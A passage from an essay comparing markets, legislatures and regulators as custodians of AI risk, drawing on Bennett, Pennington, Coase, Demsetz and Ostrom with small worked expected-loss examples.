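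Consent is harder to fit into a total. Even if a company's board made excellent decisions about releases, people could object that nobody had given it the right to decide how much risk they should run. A government has a better answer for its own citizens, who can vote it out, but not for people abroad. Pennington similarly argues that national majorities do little for those outside their borders. The objection from people abroad would count against both American private custody and an American state laboratory. It gives some support to an international body, though voters would have less control over such a body.

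Bennett's case for politics does not rely on consent. He takes efficiency as the only goal and grants that markets are largely efficient. He argues against people who want the constitution to protect markets from most new legislation. The philosophers Guido Pincione and Fernando Tesón come close to this position, since their central government would do little more than enforce contracts and guarantee people's right to leave communities they had joined. Bennett names Pennington among the writers who have made such proposals.

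His main point is that there is usually more than one efficient arrangement. Suppose three large power stations can produce as much electricity as ten small ones for 20% less. Three companies may compete too little to keep prices down, but breaking them up would lose the savings from size. Different people gain from each option, so a law that promotes efficiency doesn't settle which to choose. Even if everyone agreed to maximise total welfare, they would disagree about which policy did so, and people tend to overrate policies that benefit themselves.

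The same choice arises in AI. A few large developers could afford better security and avoid duplicating tests, but they could also charge more and put more pressure on legislators. Many small developers would have less power, but each would have less to spend on safety. Somebody has to choose between these arrangements or let one of them develop.

Bennett then argues that permanent rules would go out of date. Railways needed new laws in the nineteenth century, and cars needed others in the twentieth. A constitution that specified the government's role exactly would become inefficient as technology changed, while a vague one would need judges to interpret it, making them unelected legislators. Adopting such a constitution would also be a problem, because if voters and politicians are too ignorant to make ordinary laws, they seem unlikely to do better at making permanent ones.

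For these reasons Bennett expects attempts to avoid politics to turn out worse than putting up with democracy's faults. His argument counts against putting the choice of who manages AI risk beyond the legislature's reach, for example through a constitutional ban on licensing AI. It doesn't show that a regulator should take decisions away from developers, because a legislature could review the question every year and leave developers in charge each time.

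Suppose such a ban would avoid 2 units of loss per generation of models by preventing bad laws and lobbying. If the next generation doubled the risk of catastrophe, the unregulated firm would lose 60 units and a newly licensed one would lose 51, so the ban would add 9 units of loss. A one-in-four chance of the risk doubling would be enough to make the ban a mistake.

Bennett doesn't try to measure how badly markets or governments fail. He admits that his objections would matter little to someone with an "apocalyptic view of politics" and a very rosy view of markets. He also allows that voters' ignorance may be a reason for politicians to intervene less. Intervening less is compatible with private custody, as long as legislators can change their minds.

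### What counts as feasible

Coase and Demsetz both allowed ideals a limited role in finding improvements. Pennington thinks ideals can explain why institutions exist but can't rank them. Imagining a world without transaction costs helps to show why people need firms and courts. But in that world perfectly informed planners would do as well as perfect markets, and any government would be just if everybody always followed just rules. He wants reform proposals to come from studying how real institutions cope with ignorance and selfishness.

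Defenders of ideals reply that reformers need them to know which direction to take. An ideal can also show what is worth inventing. Suppose governments would sign a treaty limiting training runs if they could verify one another's compliance, but no reliable way to do so exists. An analyst who lists only the arrangements available today will leave out the treaty. If a research programme costing 1 unit had a 20% chance of making the treaty possible, and the treaty would save 10 units, the programme would be worth funding because its expected benefit is 2 units. The method can account for this if the analyst lists the research, which is feasible now, as an option.

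Feasibility can also depend on who has power. In the early twentieth century, Ostrom reports, the governments of Oregon and Washington stopped salmon fishermen from limiting who could fish and how much they could catch. When fishing unions along the American coast tried to impose similar limits in the 1950s, the Justice Department prosecuted them under competition law. An economist who studied American fisheries in 1960 might have concluded that fishermen could not govern themselves, when the government had stopped them from doing so. Federal and state authorities later looked for ways to share management with fishing communities.

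The same law could prevent AI developers from agreeing to delay their releases, so an analyst should check whether such an agreement is impossible or merely illegal. She should also ask why a public agency seems unable to judge frontier models. If nobody can detect a deceptive model, that problem counts equally against every custodian. If the agency can't afford enough experts, the analyst can add their salaries to its costs. If developers have persuaded legislators to keep its budget small, the agency is feasible but has powerful opponents, and the analyst should include their resistance in the changeover costs.

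### Pennington's case for markets

Pennington applies two assumptions to everyone: people make mistakes because they often don't know what they are missing, and some will abuse whatever power they get. He then compares how well markets and central authorities limit the damage.

His market order includes families, charities, cooperatives and hierarchical companies as well as sales, and groups can agree to set up larger bodies to deal with shared problems. He wants people to choose among these arrangements by joining and leaving them, without needing a majority's approval. The government would protect property, enforce contracts, settle disputes and do the few jobs where competition is impossible.

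His argument about knowledge is that an investor who misjudges the market loses money, and others learn from the mistake. A regulator's mistake affects the whole market, and no profit-and-loss account reveals it. Ten communities can also try ten policies at once, while a national government has to try them one after another. His argument about motives is that a customer can leave a bad supplier, but a citizen may have to emigrate to escape a bad regulator. He points to India between 1947 and 1991, where officials controlled business through licences and political corruption was massive.

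India's experience is a serious warning about giving officials power over a whole economy, but it is weaker evidence about an agency that licenses half a dozen developers. Pennington also blames regulation for much of the 2008 financial crisis, though he accepts that competition can cause such failures too.

His argument about learning depends on how far a mistake spreads. Suppose ten developers use different methods to contain their agents, and each method has a 1% chance of failing. If failures do only local damage, variety is valuable because the other nine developers can learn from the one that fails. If a single failure could cause a worldwide catastrophe, the chance of at least one is about 9.6%, compared with 1% if a regulator made all ten use the same method and they could fail only together. A common method would be worse for ordinary accidents and better for catastrophes, provided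 that the regulator's method was about as good as the developers' own.

Pennington accepts that there might be a strong case for collective decisions about problems such as climate change, which nobody can escape by moving to another supplier. A global body could tax carbon emissions and let countries, companies and families decide how to respond. But he warns that it might set the tax so high that the tax did more damage than the warming.

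An engineered epidemic or the loss of control over an AI system would also reach people who had never dealt with the developer. On Pennington's own reasoning, a public body might set the maximum acceptable chance of such a disaster and let developers choose how to stay below it. The body would need to measure that chance, which is much harder than measuring carbon emissions. Competing companies could continue to handle ordinary harms such as bad advice.

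Pennington doesn't discuss how a country would move from its present institutions to the ones he recommends, so he leaves out the kind of cost Cole found missing in Demsetz. Somebody must also apply his exception for problems that nobody can escape, and developers, their customers and people at risk will disagree about whether a particular model falls under it. People at risk can't settle the disagreement by taking their business elsewhere, so a legislature has a role even in a society that follows most of his advice.
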